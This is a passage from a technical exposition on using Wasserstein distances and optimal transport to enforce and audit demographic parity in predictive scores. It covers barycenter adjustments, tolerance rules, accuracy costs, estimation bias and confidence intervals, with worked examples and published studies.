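| 0 to 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.175 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
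| 0.75 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.825 |

The person in A with a score of 0.4 has rank 0.5. The score at that rank in B is 0.3, so if the groups are the same size, both people get a new score of 0.35. The order of people within each group stays the same.

Chzhen and colleagues illustrate the formula with salaries. Two candidates with the same rank in their groups get the same salary, which is closer to the majority candidate's original salary. If group A is 75% of the population, a candidate from A at 0.4 and one from B at 0.3 both get 0.375. The employer's total salary bill stays the same, because three people in A lose 0.025 each for every person in B who gains 0.075.

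Instead of minimizing squared loss, Jiang and colleagues use a barycenter based on W_1 to change as few decisions as possible on average over cut-offs. With two groups of unequal size, total movement is smallest when the larger group's scores stay put and the smaller group's scores move the whole way. Squared loss penalizes long moves more heavily, so minimizing it moves both groups' scores. On the Adult data, their post-processing cut the summed disparity to 0.042, about as far as the training penalty did, with a lower error rate at a cut-off of 0.5 (0.174 against 0.199).

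A developer has to estimate f* from people with known outcomes, but can estimate the ranks and quantiles from people whose outcomes are unknown. Chzhen and colleagues split each group's unlabelled sample in half, use one half for ranks and the other for quantiles, and add a tiny random number to every score to break ties. Their guarantees hold for any starting model. Let n be the sample size in the smaller group. At any cut-off, the approval gap averaged over the samples the developer might have drawn is at most 2/(n + 2), but errors in different samples can cancel in this average. The largest gap across cut-offs for the predictor actually built is at most 6/√(n + 1) on average. With n = 1,000, the two limits are 0.002 and 0.19. The second is the relevant one for a lender who builds a single predictor.

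The same formula can also work for a stricter definition of fairness. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, argue that demographic parity compares whole groups and can miss unfairness among people of equal ability. They apply the rank formula separately within levels of ability, so two students of equal ability who rank equally in their own groups get the same predicted grade. The method assumes there is already a way to infer ability from the recorded data. It also needs more data, because each narrow ability level contains few students.

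### Allowing a tolerance

Wang and colleagues require only that the Wasserstein distance between every pair of groups be at most a tolerance ε. Under squared loss with two groups, the best predictor again has a formula. Let Δ*(u) be the gap between the groups' original scores at rank u, and Δ(u) the gap after adjustment. The adjustment adds

p_A p_B × (average over ranks of (Δ* − Δ)²)

to the mean squared error, plus a term for any change in the groups' weighted average score at each rank. Changing that average would increase the error without bringing the groups closer, so the best adjustment leaves it alone. It remains to choose the smallest change in the gaps that meets the tolerance, and the answer depends on which distance the tolerance limits.

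If one group has scores of 0.32, 0.46, 0.62 and 0.80, and another has scores of 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, the distances between them are W_1 = 0.10, W_2 ≈ 0.12 and W_∞ = 0.20. The table shows the gaps left when the tolerance is half the original distance.

| Original gap | Gap under W_1 | Gap under W_2 | Gap under W_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.06 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
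| 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The error grows with the square of the reduction, so each further reduction at a rank adds more error than the last. Under W_1, closing a gap by 0.01 lowers the distance by the same amount at any rank where a gap remains. The plan with the least error for a given distance therefore shrinks every gap by λ, or to zero if the gap is smaller than λ, which statisticians call soft-thresholding. In the example, λ is 0.06.

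Under W_2, reducing a gap lowers the distance in proportion to the gap that remains, so larger gaps are worth reducing by more. The best plan multiplies every gap by the same factor, ε divided by the original W_2. W_∞ depends only on the largest gap, so the best plan reduces every gap above ε to ε and leaves the others unchanged. None of these rules changes the order of scores within a group.

The W_1 rule leaves a gap of 0.14 at the top, while the other two leave 0.10. This difference matters to a designer who worries most about the largest gaps. Part of the W_1 rule's adjustment goes toward removing small gaps that may not matter to anyone.

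Allowing a tolerance ε can add much less error than requiring exact parity. Under W_2 the added error is p_A p_B (W_2 − ε)², so closing half the distance adds only a quarter as much error as closing all of it. Simulations by Wang and colleagues fit this pattern. In one with a difference across the whole score distribution, halving the tolerance removed almost half the W_2 gap on new data and produced about a quarter of the full increase in error. In a simulated yes/no task, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.2% with zero tolerance, but only to 74.6% with a tolerance of 57% of the original W_∞ distance.

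Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, limit unfairness to a share ε of the original model's, measured by the weighted squared W_2 distance to the barycenter. The best predictor is then √ε times the unconstrained predictor plus (1 − √ε) times the exactly fair one, which is the W_2 rule in another form. A relative tolerance has a weakness for auditing, since a very unfair model may keep a large gap and still pass. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) penalizes disparity instead of setting a hard limit.

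With three or more groups, Wang and colleagues compute the adjustment numerically. In a simulation with groups of 20%, 30% and 50% and a tolerance of half the original gap, the smallest group's scores moved almost three times as far as the largest group's.

### Predicted incomes in California

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 207,019 working adults from the 2018 American Community Survey in California. They trained a gradient-boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, to predict the logarithm of income from age, education, occupation, hours, sex and four other inputs. They used race only to define the groups, not as an input. They used 40% of the records to train the model, 30% to learn the adjustment (the calibration data) and 30% to test it (the held-out data).

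For White and non-White adults, the unadjusted model explained about 58% of the variation in log income (R² = 0.5817). The held-out W_1 between the groups was 0.187, or roughly a 20% difference in income. Setting the tolerance to zero cut the held-out gap by more than 90% and lowered R² by 0.0078. Raising the tolerance to about half the original gap recovered about 61% of the lost R². Using W_2 instead of W_1 made little difference.

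The adjusted calibration curves met the tolerance to within about 10⁻¹⁵. The held-out gap was still above zero because the method learns the curves and ranks from one sample and applies them to other people. The gap was larger with three groups. For White, Black and Asian adults, setting the tolerance to zero reduced the largest held-out gap from 0.279 to 0.082. Reporting the tolerance as the model's disparity would therefore have wrongly implied exact parity.

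White adults made up about three quarters of the three-group calibration sample, but at every tolerance the largest held-out gap was between Black and Asian adults. Comparing each group only with White adults would have missed this gap.

The loss of accuracy was small, but the experiment used a single split of the data, and the trees treated codes for categories such as occupation as ordinary numbers. The results are weak evidence about other tasks, because the loss depends on how far apart the groups are initially.

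### What parity costs in accuracy

Le Gouic and colleagues give the exact cost under squared loss. If each group's scores have a density, the smallest increase in mean squared error under exact parity is

Σ_s p_s W_2²(μ_s, barycenter),

where μ_s is the distribution of f* in group s. With two groups this equals p_A p_B W_2²(A, B). In the eight-person example with equal groups it is 0.25 × 0.0075 ≈ 0.0019, which is tiny next to the 0.25 that a model would get by predicting 0.5 for every yes/no outcome. No cleverer method can do better. A similar bound covers looser requirements that depend only on the groups' score distributions, such as a limit on how much the groups' average scores vary.

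Zhao proves a bound that depends on outcomes instead of scores and holds for every p ≥ 1. If a predictor satisfies parity, then

error in A + error in B ≥ W_p(outcomes in A, outcomes in B),

where the error is the p-th root of the average p-th power of the prediction mistakes. Pairing each person's prediction with their own outcome is one way to transport the predictions onto the outcomes, so a group's error is at least the Wasserstein distance between them. Under parity both groups have the same distribution of predictions. The triangle inequality then gives the bound, since going from A's outcomes to the shared predictions and on to B's outcomes can't be shorter than going directly.

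In the earlier example, three of four people in A repay and one of four in B does, so the distance between outcomes is 0.5. Any predictor that satisfies parity must therefore have average absolute errors that add up to at least 0.5 across the two groups, even if the data would otherwise allow perfect predictions.

The overall error can hide this. Its lower bound is the smaller group's population share times the distance, so if B is 10% of the population, the bound is only 0.05. A model could predict A perfectly and still have an average error of 0.5 for B. Zhao therefore recommends the balanced error, which averages the two groups' errors with equal weight. The barycenter formula with size weights raises the same concern, since it moved B three times as far as A when A was 75% of the population.

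When outcomes are noisy or the developer allows a tolerance, Zhao subtracts the tolerance and twice the sum of the groups' unavoidable errors from the bound. With enough noise, the bound falls below zero and becomes uninformative. Both results also treat recorded outcomes as the truth, even when those outcomes are biased.

### Predicting without the group label

The barycenter formula requires each person's group, because it ranks people within their own group. The law may forbid using the group, or the lender may not know it. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (Divol and Gaucher, 2024) derives the best fair predictor for two groups when the predictor can use only the other characteristics x.

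Their starting point is that some profiles x are more common in one group and some in the other. Parity holds exactly when the profiles over-represented in group 1 and those over-represented in group 2 get the same distribution of predictions, counting each profile by the size of its excess. Profiles equally common in both groups need no adjustment. The best predictor again comes from a barycenter problem, but it has no explicit formula. It depends on a person's characteristics only through two numbers, the ordinary prediction η(x) = E[Y | x] and

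Δ(x) ∝ P(group 1 | x)/p_1 − P(group 2 | x)/p_2,

which measures how strongly the profile points to one group. Moving a prediction from η to y costs (η − y)²/|Δ|, so the adjustment falls mainly on people whose profiles are typical of their group.

The predictor thus estimates the group attribute it is not allowed to use. Divol and Gaucher describe this as indirect disparate treatment, meaning that people are still treated differently because of their group. The predictor can also rely on characteristics that reveal a person's group but are unrelated to the outcome.

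Enforcing parity without the label can also be unfair within a group. Divol and Gaucher prove that if the ordinary predictions violate parity and no profile reveals the group with certainty, every predictor that satisfies parity without the label changes the order of some people in the same group. Suppose predicted salaries are higher for men, and one woman's CV resembles a typical man's. The adjustment lowers predictions for such CVs, so she may fall below a less qualified woman whose CV is typical of women. The barycenter formula, which uses the label, would have kept the two women in order.

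Without noise, a predictor that uses the group does not always lose more accuracy in reaching parity than one that doesn't use it. Zhao states informally that it does, because it is more accurate to begin with. For a counterexample, suppose ability has the same distribution in groups A and B, but a test measures A's ability exactly and understates B's by ten points. A predictor that uses the group can add the ten points back, so it is perfectly accurate and already satisfies parity. A predictor that uses only the test score gives B lower predictions on average and has to lose accuracy to reach parity.

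Jiang and colleagues also train a version of their penalized model that does not need the group label at prediction time, because it uses the label only to compute the penalty. On the Adult data, this version had a lower summed disparity than the version that takes the label as an input (0.023 against 0.044) but a higher error rate at a threshold of 0.5 (0.230 against 0.199). It still needs the label during training, so American consumer lenders cannot use it.

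## Why the distance is hard to estimate from samples

The plug-in estimate is almost always positive, even under exact parity, and the excess can be large. Suppose men's and women's scores are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an auditor draws 100 people from each group. The estimate of W_1 averages about 0.044, although the true distance is zero.

### Why the estimate is too high on average

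The upward bias also occurs when there isn't exact parity. For W_1, the proof uses the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, by which the true W_1 is the largest difference between the two populations' averages of ψ, over all functions ψ with slopes between −1 and 1. Let ψ* be a function that gives this largest difference. Sample averages are unbiased, so the difference between the two sample averages of ψ* equals the true W_1 on average. The plug-in estimate is the largest difference between sample averages over every ψ, so in every sample it is at least as large as the difference for ψ*. Its average is therefore at least the true W_1. A model tested on its own training data looks too good for the same reason, since it was fitted to the random variation in that sample.

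For other values of p, the theorem has a version with two functions, which one can picture as a removal firm's price list. The firm charges φ(x) to collect a unit of mass at x and ψ(y) to deliver it at y, and never charges more for a journey than the journey costs:

φ(x) + ψ(y) ≤ |x − y|^p for all x and y.

The firm's total bill can't exceed the transport cost of any plan. Kantorovich duality adds that the best price list earns exactly the smallest transport cost. The best list for the populations, (φ*, ψ*), is also a legitimate list for the samples, though usually not the best one, so

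E[plug-in cost] ≥ E[sample average of φ* in A + sample average of ψ* in B] = true cost.

Del Barrio and colleagues give this argument in their paper on fairness testing. It holds for every sample size and every pair of score distributions with a finite transport cost.

The guarantee that sample estimates are not too low on average applies to the transport cost but, for p > 1, not to its p-th root, W_p. Suppose everyone in group B scores 0, while half of group A scores 0 and the other half scores 1. The true W_2² is 0.5, so W_2 is about 0.71. If the auditor samples one person from each group, the estimate of W_2 is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it averages 0.5, which is too low. At exact parity the true distance is zero, so the estimate cannot be too low.

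### The size of the bias for uniform scores

The figure of 0.044 comes from a short calculation. With scores uniform on [0, 1], the share of a sample that scores x or less is an average of n yes/no answers, each "yes" with probability x. Its variance is x(1 − x)/n. The gap between two independent samples has twice that variance and is roughly normal. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. W_1 is the area between the two distribution functions, so

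E[W_1] ≈ √(2/n) × √(2/π) × ∫₀¹ √(x(1 − x)) dx.

The curve √(x(1 − x)) is a half-circle of radius ½, with area π/8. The whole expression comes to about 0.443/√n.

For W_2², the calculation needs the gaps between the two quantile functions. Multiplied by √n, the error of a sample's distribution function behaves in large samples like a Brownian bridge. This is a random path B(u) that starts at 0 when u = 0, returns to 0 when u = 1, and in between has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance u(1 − u). Uniform scores have a distribution function with slope 1, so an error in rank translates into an equal error in score, and the quantile function has the same kind of error. The gap between two samples at rank u then has variance 2u(1 − u)/n, and

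E[W_2²] ≈ (2/n) × ∫₀¹ u(1 − u) du = 1/(3n).

When both groups' scores come from the same uniform distribution, the expected W_2² between samples of size n is exactly 1/(3(n + 1)). With 100 people per group, the expected W_1 is about 0.044 and the expected W_2² about 0.0033. With 1,000 per group, they are about 0.014 and 0.00033. Physicists study the same quantities as a matching problem. In *Random Euclidean matching problems in one dimension*, Caracciolo, D'Achille and Sicuro (2017) pair two sets of N random points on a line to minimize the average p-th power of the distance between paired points. They find that this average shrinks like N^(−p/2) for p > 1.

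The bias is large compared with the estimate's random variation. At parity with 100 people per group, the estimate of W_1 has a standard deviation of about 0.019, so a typical estimate of 0.044 is more than two standard deviations above the true value of zero. With 30 people per group, the expected estimate is about 0.08, so a perfectly fair model would fail a tolerance of 0.08 about half the time. In the eight-person example, W_1 was 0.075, but two groups of four people drawn from the same uniform distribution differ by about 0.20 on average, so those eight scores are no evidence of a disparity.

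When the groups have different sizes, 1/n + 1/m replaces 2/n in both formulas, and the smaller group contributes the larger term. With 100 women and 100 men, the expected W_1 at parity is 0.044. Raising the number of men to 10,000 only reduces it to 0.031, and adding more men barely reduces it further.

This is a problem for audits that compare many groups. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common summaries of disparity across groups are biased upward because they ignore sampling variation, especially when some groups are small. Practitioners sometimes respond by dropping the small groups, which excludes people who may already be marginalised. If they keep those groups and trust the inflated figures, they may impose an unnecessary fairness constraint that makes the model worse for everyone.

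### The bias when the groups do differ

Now let B's scores be uniform too, but higher than A's by a constant δ. The table shows what an auditor can expect with 100 people per group.

| True shift δ | True W_1 | Expected estimate of W_1 | True W_2² | Expected estimate of W_2² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.044 | 0 | 0.0033 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.062 | 0.0025 | 0.0058 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.0400 | 0.0433 |

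The bias in W_1 disappears as the groups move apart. Around the median, the sampling error in the gap between the groups has a standard deviation of about 0.07. If the true gap is 0.20, errors rarely reverse its sign, so positive and negative errors cancel in the average. If the true gap is 0.05, errors often reverse its sign, and they don't fully cancel because the absolute value makes negative gaps positive.

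The bias in W_2² stays at 0.0033 whatever the shift. This is small compared with a true value of 0.04 but larger than a true value of 0.0025. According to Papp and Sherlock (2022), in *Bounds on Wasserstein distances between continuous distributions using independent samples*, the main weakness of the plug-in estimate is that, for a given sample size, its bias doesn't shrink in proportion to the distance.

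Their remedy is to subtract an estimate of the bias. The auditor takes two separate samples from A and one from B, all of the same size, and calculates

W_2²(B's sample, A's first sample) − W_2²(A's second sample, A's first sample).

The true value of the second term is zero, so all of it is bias. Under exact parity, or when the groups differ only by a shift, the corrected estimate is right on average. It is too high on average if B is more spread out than A, in the sense that the optimal transport map from B to A never moves two scores further apart. It is too low on average if A is more spread out than B in the same sense. Papp and Sherlock expect this condition on spread to be impossible to check in most applications, although in their simulations the estimate was sometimes still too high on average when the condition failed. The correction suits an audit with one large group, which can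 supply two samples without loss. If both groups are small, splitting one of them makes the estimate noisier.

### How the estimate changes its behaviour at parity

Even after a bias correction, how far a single estimate may be from the true distance depends on the shape of the estimate's sampling distribution, which changes as the groups' distributions become more similar.

Schindl and Wasserman (2026), in *Distributional Discontinuity Design*, illustrate the change with a simpler problem, estimating the square of a mean. Take n observations from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and estimate μ² by the squared sample average M². The estimate splits into three parts:

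M² = μ² + 2μ(M − μ) + (M − μ)².

The error M² − μ² is the sum of 2μ(M − μ), which is normal and of order 1/√n, and (M − μ)², which is of order 1/n and can't be negative. With σ = 1, n = 100 and μ = 1, the first term has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the second averages 0.01, so the error is nearly normal. If μ = 0, the first term is zero and the error is M². In that case nM²/σ² has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which is strongly skewed. At μ = 0.1, the first term has a standard deviation of 0.02, only twice the average of the second, so the error's distribution is neither normal nor chi-square.

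W_2² splits in the same way. Let g(u) be the true gap between the groups at rank u and e(u) the sampling error in that gap. Then

∫(g + e)² du = ∫g² du + 2∫g·e du + ∫e² du.

For uniform scores with 100 people per group and a shift of 0.20, the middle term has a standard deviation of 0.016, about five times the average of the last term (0.0033). With a shift of 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.004, and the two terms are about the same size. At parity, g is zero at every rank, so only the last term remains.

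The same reasoning works for any p > 1. A small error e changes |g|^p by about p|g|^(p−1)e, up to sign, and this is zero where g = 0. In their 2025 review of limit theorems, del Barrio and colleagues state the result for a sample of n people from one group compared with a fully known distribution. Away from parity,

√n × (plug-in cost − its expected value) → a normal distribution with mean zero,

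provided that both distributions have finite moments of order 2p, as all bounded scores do, and that the known distribution has no gap in its support, the range where scores occur. The next section gives the variance and the conditions for replacing the expected value with the true cost. At parity that variance is zero. The normal limit collapses to a single point and says only that the error is smaller than 1/√n. To see the actual distribution, one has to multiply the cost by n^(p/2) instead of √n:

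n^(p/2) × (plug-in cost) → ∫₀¹ |B(u)|^p / f(Q(u))^p du.

B is the Brownian bridge, Q the quantile function and f the density of the scores. With two samples of n people each, the right-hand side is 2^(p/2) times as large. The density converts errors in rank into errors in score. Where scores are sparse, neighbouring ranks have scores that are far apart, so a small error in rank becomes a large error in score. For uniform scores the density is 1 everywhere, and averaging the integral for p = 2 gives the 1/(3n) above.

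The estimated transport cost thus differs from its true value by an amount of order n^(−1/2) when the groups differ, and of order n^(−p/2) at parity. Neither limit describes the estimate well when the true gap is about as large as the sampling error. With uniform scores, this happens at gaps of around 0.07 for 100 people per group and around 0.02 for 1,000. Many models adjusted by the methods of the previous section will have gaps in this range, because those methods are designed to make gaps small. A procedure designed for one regime can be badly wrong in the other, and so can the ordinary bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by resampling the data.

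### The separate case of W_1

The slope of the absolute value jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so the argument that made the normal term vanish for p > 1 doesn't apply to W_1. The error in the estimate of W_1 is of order n^(−1/2) whether or not the groups differ, but the shape of its distribution is different in the two cases.

The shape of the sampling error in W_1 depends on whether the groups' distribution functions differ or coincide at each cut-off. Where they differ, sampling errors add to or subtract from the gap and keep their sign, so they contribute a normal error. Where they coincide, only the error's absolute value counts, and the contribution is not normal. The limit for W_1 is therefore normal only if the functions coincide on a set of scores of total length zero, ignoring scores below or above everyone in both groups. Crossings at single points do not affect this. At parity the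 functions coincide everywhere, so the limit is not normal. For one sample compared with its true distribution F, √n × W_1 converges in distribution to ∫|B(F(x))| dx, where B is a Brownian bridge.

Distribution functions can coincide over part of the range even when the groups clearly differ, and some fairness methods make them coincide deliberately. In the example from the previous section, the W_1 rule of Wang and colleagues made the groups identical over the lower half of the ranks. The tail version of parity makes them identical above a threshold. In an audit of such a model, the true W_1 would be well above zero, but the error of its estimate would not be normal. The bias also doesn't become negligible relative to the random error, since both shrink like 1/√n over the stretch where the functions coincide. The estimate of W_2 has a normal limit for such a model if the scores have no gaps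 or ties.

### Gaps, tails and tied scores

The limit at parity is useful only if its integral is finite, which depends on the density. Bobkov and Ledoux (2020), in *One-Dimensional Empirical Measures, Order Statistics, and Kantorovich Transport Distances*, study the regularity integral

J_p = ∫₀¹ (√(u(1 − u)) / f(Q(u)))^p du.

Apart from a factor of 1/√n, the numerator is the typical error in rank, and dividing by the density converts it into an error in score. For uniform scores, J_1 = π/8 and J_2 = 1/6, which are the two integrals in the earlier calculation. Bobkov and Ledoux prove that a sample's W_p distance from its own population shrinks at the standard rate of n^(−1/2) exactly when J_p is finite. For p > 1, J_p can be finite only if the density is positive almost everywhere on a single interval.

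A gap in the scores slows convergence because chance differences between the samples have to be matched across it. Suppose half of each group scores between 0 and 0.4 and the other half between 0.6 and 1. In two samples of 1,000 people, the shares below the gap differ by about 1.8 percentage points on average, even though the true shares are equal. The surplus people have to be matched with scores at least 0.2 away, so the expected W_2² is at least 0.018 × 0.2² ≈ 0.0007. This is more than twice the expected W_2² for uniform scores (0.00033). With 10,000 people per group, the lower bound is about seven times the uniform value, because the difference in shares shrinks like 1/√n while W_2² for uniform scores shrinks like 1/n.

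A range with few scores has a similar but milder effect. If 2% of people score between 0.4 and 0.6 and the rest are spread evenly on either side, J_2 is finite but about 3.6 times its value for uniform scores. In large samples, the expected W_2² at parity is larger by the same factor.

Tied scores are the extreme case, because every stretch between two possible values is a gap. If scores can only be 0 or 1, and the shares of the two groups that score 1 are a and b, Bobkov and Ledoux show that W_p = |a − b|^(1/p). The sampling error in a − b is of order n^(−1/2), so at parity the estimated W_p is of order n^(−1/(2p)), which for p = 2 is n^(−1/4). The table compares uniform scores with 0/1 scores where the true share of 1s is 50% in both groups.

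| People per group | Expected W_1, uniform | Expected W_1, 0/1 | Root of expected W_2², uniform | Root of expected W_2², 0/1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.044 | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.0044 | 0.0056 | 0.0058 | 0.075 |

With 10,000 people per group, an auditor using W_2 on perfectly fair 0/1 scores would typically report a distance of around 0.07. Real scores usually take more than two values, but a small decision tree or a points-based scorecard may produce only a dozen. Some post-processing methods add a tiny random number to every score, which breaks the ties but leaves the gaps between values almost as wide as before.

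Heavy tails also make J_p infinite, because the highest and lowest scores lie far apart. Manole, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020) note in *Minimax Confidence Intervals for the Sliced Wasserstein Distance* that for a normal distribution J_p is finite only when p is below 2. The effect on estimation is usually small. For bell-shaped and other log-concave distributions, Bobkov and Ledoux find that the W_2 distance between the sample and the true distribution shrinks at least as fast as √(log n / n), which is barely slower than the standard rate. The slowdown is greater for p above 2. Probabilities have no heavy tails because they lie between 0 and 1, but their log-odds can. If the probabilities are uniform, J_2 is 1/6 on the probability scale and infinite on the log-odds scale, so a change of scale alone can make the distance harder to estimate. Trimming, which ignores a fixed share of the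 highest and lowest ranks, makes J_p finite for a normal distribution but does not help with a gap in the middle of a distribution.

W_1 avoids most of these difficulties. J_1 equals ∫√(F(x)(1 − F(x))) dx, which doesn't involve the density and is finite for every bounded score, even with gaps or ties. On a scale from 0 to 1, the expected W_1 at parity is at most ½√(1/n + 1/m) for any distribution, or 0.071 with 100 people per group. Tied or clustered scores are therefore a strong statistical reason to prefer W_1 to W_2.

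Gaps and ties slow convergence only near parity. For the trimmed distance, Manole and colleagues prove that the plug-in estimate's error is of order n^(−1/2) if the true distance stays above some fixed positive value, even when J_p is infinite. If J_p is infinite and the true distance can be arbitrarily small, the worst-case error is of order n^(−1/(2p)). They also show that no other estimator can improve on these rates in the worst case. *Empirical optimal transport on countable metric spaces* (2017) finds the same two rates for discrete scores. For these scores, the estimate's limiting distribution may not be normal even when the groups differ.

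| Score distribution, p > 1 | Error in W_p, groups clearly different | Error in W_p, at parity |
|---|---|---|
| J_p finite | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) |
| Gaps or ties | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/(2p)) |

### Scores and feature vectors

Estimation is much harder when the distance is between groups' inputs, such as income, age, debt and years in a job taken together. As a sample grows, points on a line quickly get close together, but points in a space with many dimensions remain far apart. With n people spread over a cube in d dimensions, the nearest person in another sample is typically at a distance of order n^(−1/d), and no transport plan can match people more closely than that. *Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) traces this line of research to Richard Dudley, who bounded the W_1 distance between a sample and its population in 1969.

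For bounded data in d > 2p dimensions, W_p between a sample of size n and its population shrinks no faster in general than n^(−1/d). When two groups have identical distributions, halving the distance measured between their samples takes four times as many people for a single smooth score, but 2^10 = 1,024 times as many for ten inputs. According to *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018), data that take separate values, and so contain ties, converge at the rate n^(−1/(2p)) in any number of dimensions. This is slower than the best rate for a single score but faster than n^(−1/d) when d is large.

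The error in an estimated transport cost can shrink faster than the distance between a sample and its population. *Sharp Convergence Rates for Empirical Optimal Transport with Smooth Costs* (Manole and Niles-Weed, 2021) shows that with a smooth cost, such as squared distance, the error is of order n^(−2/d) in high dimensions instead of n^(−1/d). Even so, with ten inputs (d = 10), ten times as much data reduces the error by only about 37%, whereas for a single score at parity it reduces the expected W_2² by 90%.

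An auditor of a finished model can avoid this curse of dimensionality, because the model has already reduced each person's inputs to one number. It is harder to avoid for developers who repair the inputs before training, or who penalise the distance between the groups' internal features in a neural network. One option for them is the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects the data onto many directions, calculates the one-dimensional distance in each and averages the results. Its convergence rate doesn't depend on the number of inputs, but it is generally a weaker measure than the full distance, so two groups that look close on the sliced distance may be further apart on the full one.

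## Intervals from the normal approximation

The standard way to build a confidence interval is to show that the estimate is nearly normal in large samples, estimate its standard error, and extend the interval about two standard errors either side. Statisticians in Toulouse and Valladolid did this for Wasserstein distances between scores in 2018. They also did it for the disparate impact ratio, a simpler case that illustrates the method.

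### An interval for the disparate impact ratio

Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning*, complain that researchers often use fairness criteria "as a score without statistical control". When researchers do report intervals, they usually resample the data and assume a normal distribution that the observations do not follow.

Their alternative is the delta method. An approval rate is an average of yes/no answers, so it is nearly normal in a large sample. The same holds for a smooth function of approval rates, whose standard error depends on how steep the function is. Let a be the approval rate among n minority applicants and b the rate among m majority applicants. The standard error of the ratio a/b then works out as

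(a/b) × √((1 − a)/(na) + (1 − b)/(mb)).

Suppose a lender approves 40% of 1,000 minority applicants and 50% of 1,000 majority applicants. The ratio of approval rates is 0.8, its standard error is 0.04, and the 95% interval runs from 0.72 to 0.88. With the same approval rates but only 100 applicants in each group, the interval runs from 0.55 to 1.05. The ratio equals the four-fifths benchmark in both cases, but the smaller sample is compatible with either a severe disparity or none.

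In the Adult data, women are 0.36 times as likely as men to earn over $50,000 (interval 0.34 to 0.39). Besse and colleagues trained two models to predict who earns that much, and the ratio in the predictions was 0.25 for a logistic regression (0.21 to 0.30) and 0.32 for a random forest (0.27 to 0.37). They conclude that both models reinforce the disparity in the data. I find this convincing for the logistic regression but less so for the forest, because the forest's interval overlaps the one for the data. Removing sex from the inputs barely changed either ratio. In the German credit data, the ratio by origin was 0.77, which is below the benchmark, but its interval (0.68 to 0.87) extends above it.

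A ratio describes one cut-off, so an auditor of scores needs an interval for a distance between whole distributions. In her doctoral thesis, *Fair Learning*, Gordaliza Pastor chooses Wasserstein distances over total variation, even though total variation is linked to predicting the group. She points out that no uniformly consistent test can establish that the total variation distance is below a small tolerance, meaning that no test becomes reliable for all pairs of distributions as the samples grow.

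### The limit theorem

The theorem first appeared in the 2018 preprint by del Barrio and colleagues. The journal version is del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2019), in *A central limit theorem for Lp transportation cost on the real line*, and Gordaliza Pastor's thesis includes it as a chapter. Take independent samples of n people from group A and m from group B, and let both grow so that n/(n + m) approaches a share λ strictly between 0 and 1. For any p > 1,

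√(nm/(n + m)) × (plug-in cost − its expected value) → a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance (1 − λ)σ_A² + λσ_B².

The two variances come from the removal firm's price list in the previous section. Let T(x) be the score in group B at the rank that x has in group A. The best collection price φ(x) is a function whose slope at x is

p × |x − T(x)|^(p−1), with a plus sign if x is above T(x) and a minus sign if it is below.

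σ_A² is the variance of φ across the people in group A, and σ_B² is the variance of the corresponding delivery price across group B. Prices enter because they measure how much each person adds to the cost. If a sample happens to contain too many people with high prices, the plug-in cost comes out too high. The 2025 review by del Barrio and colleagues outlines the proof, which replaces one person in the sample at a time and bounds the change in the cost. The bound implies that almost all of the random variation in the plug-in cost comes from the sample average of the prices. That is an ordinary average, so it has a normal limit.

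The theorem gives the plug-in cost a standard error of √(σ_A²/n + σ_B²/m), the same form as for a difference between two means.

The theorem requires finite moments of order 2p, which all bounded scores have. For unbounded scores, this condition cannot be weakened. If everyone in group B scores 0, the plug-in cost is the average of |x|^p over group A's sample, and an average has a normal limit of this kind only if |x|^p has finite variance.

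The other condition matters more for real scores. Both quantile functions must be continuous, so the scores cannot have gaps. Suppose half of group A scores 0.2 and half 0.8, while half of group B scores 0.3 and half 0.9. The optimal plan moves everyone by 0.1, so W_2² is 0.01. Two samples rarely have exactly the same share of low scorers, so the plan must move some people across the gap. The squared distance is then 0.49 for a move from 0.2 to 0.9, or 0.25 for a move from 0.8 to 0.3, instead of 0.01. Any imbalance therefore raises the estimate, which can never fall below 0.01 and averages about 0.03 with 100 people per group. An error that is never negative cannot be approximately normal, so the interval fails here even though the groups clearly differ.

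The condition can hold even when scores are tied. If a lender caps scores at 1 and many people reach the cap, the quantile function is still continuous as long as the other scores leave no gap below 1.

The journal version adds the case p = 1. As the previous section explained, the limit is then normal only if the two distribution functions coincide on a set of scores of total length zero, but gaps do not prevent normality.

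### The standard error from sorted scores

Nobody knows the true prices, so del Barrio and colleagues estimate them from the samples. The calculation needs only sorted scores:

1. Sort group A's scores from lowest to highest, x_1 to x_n.
2. For each j from 2 to n, find y_j, the score in B's sample at rank (j − 1)/n, and compute |x_j − y_j|^p − |x_(j−1) − y_j|^p.
3. Add these increments up from the bottom to get a running total d_i for each person, starting from d_1 = 0.
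4. Take the variance of the n running totals, dividing by n. This is the estimate of σ_A².
5. Swap the groups and repeat to estimate σ_B².

The running total d_i is the estimated Kantorovich potential at the i-th lowest score. The steps below compute it for p = 2 and group A of the eight-person example.

| Score in A | B's score at the rank below | Increment | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | – | – | 0 |
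| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3² − 0.1² = 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3² − 0.1² = 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2² − 0² = 0.04 | 0.20 |

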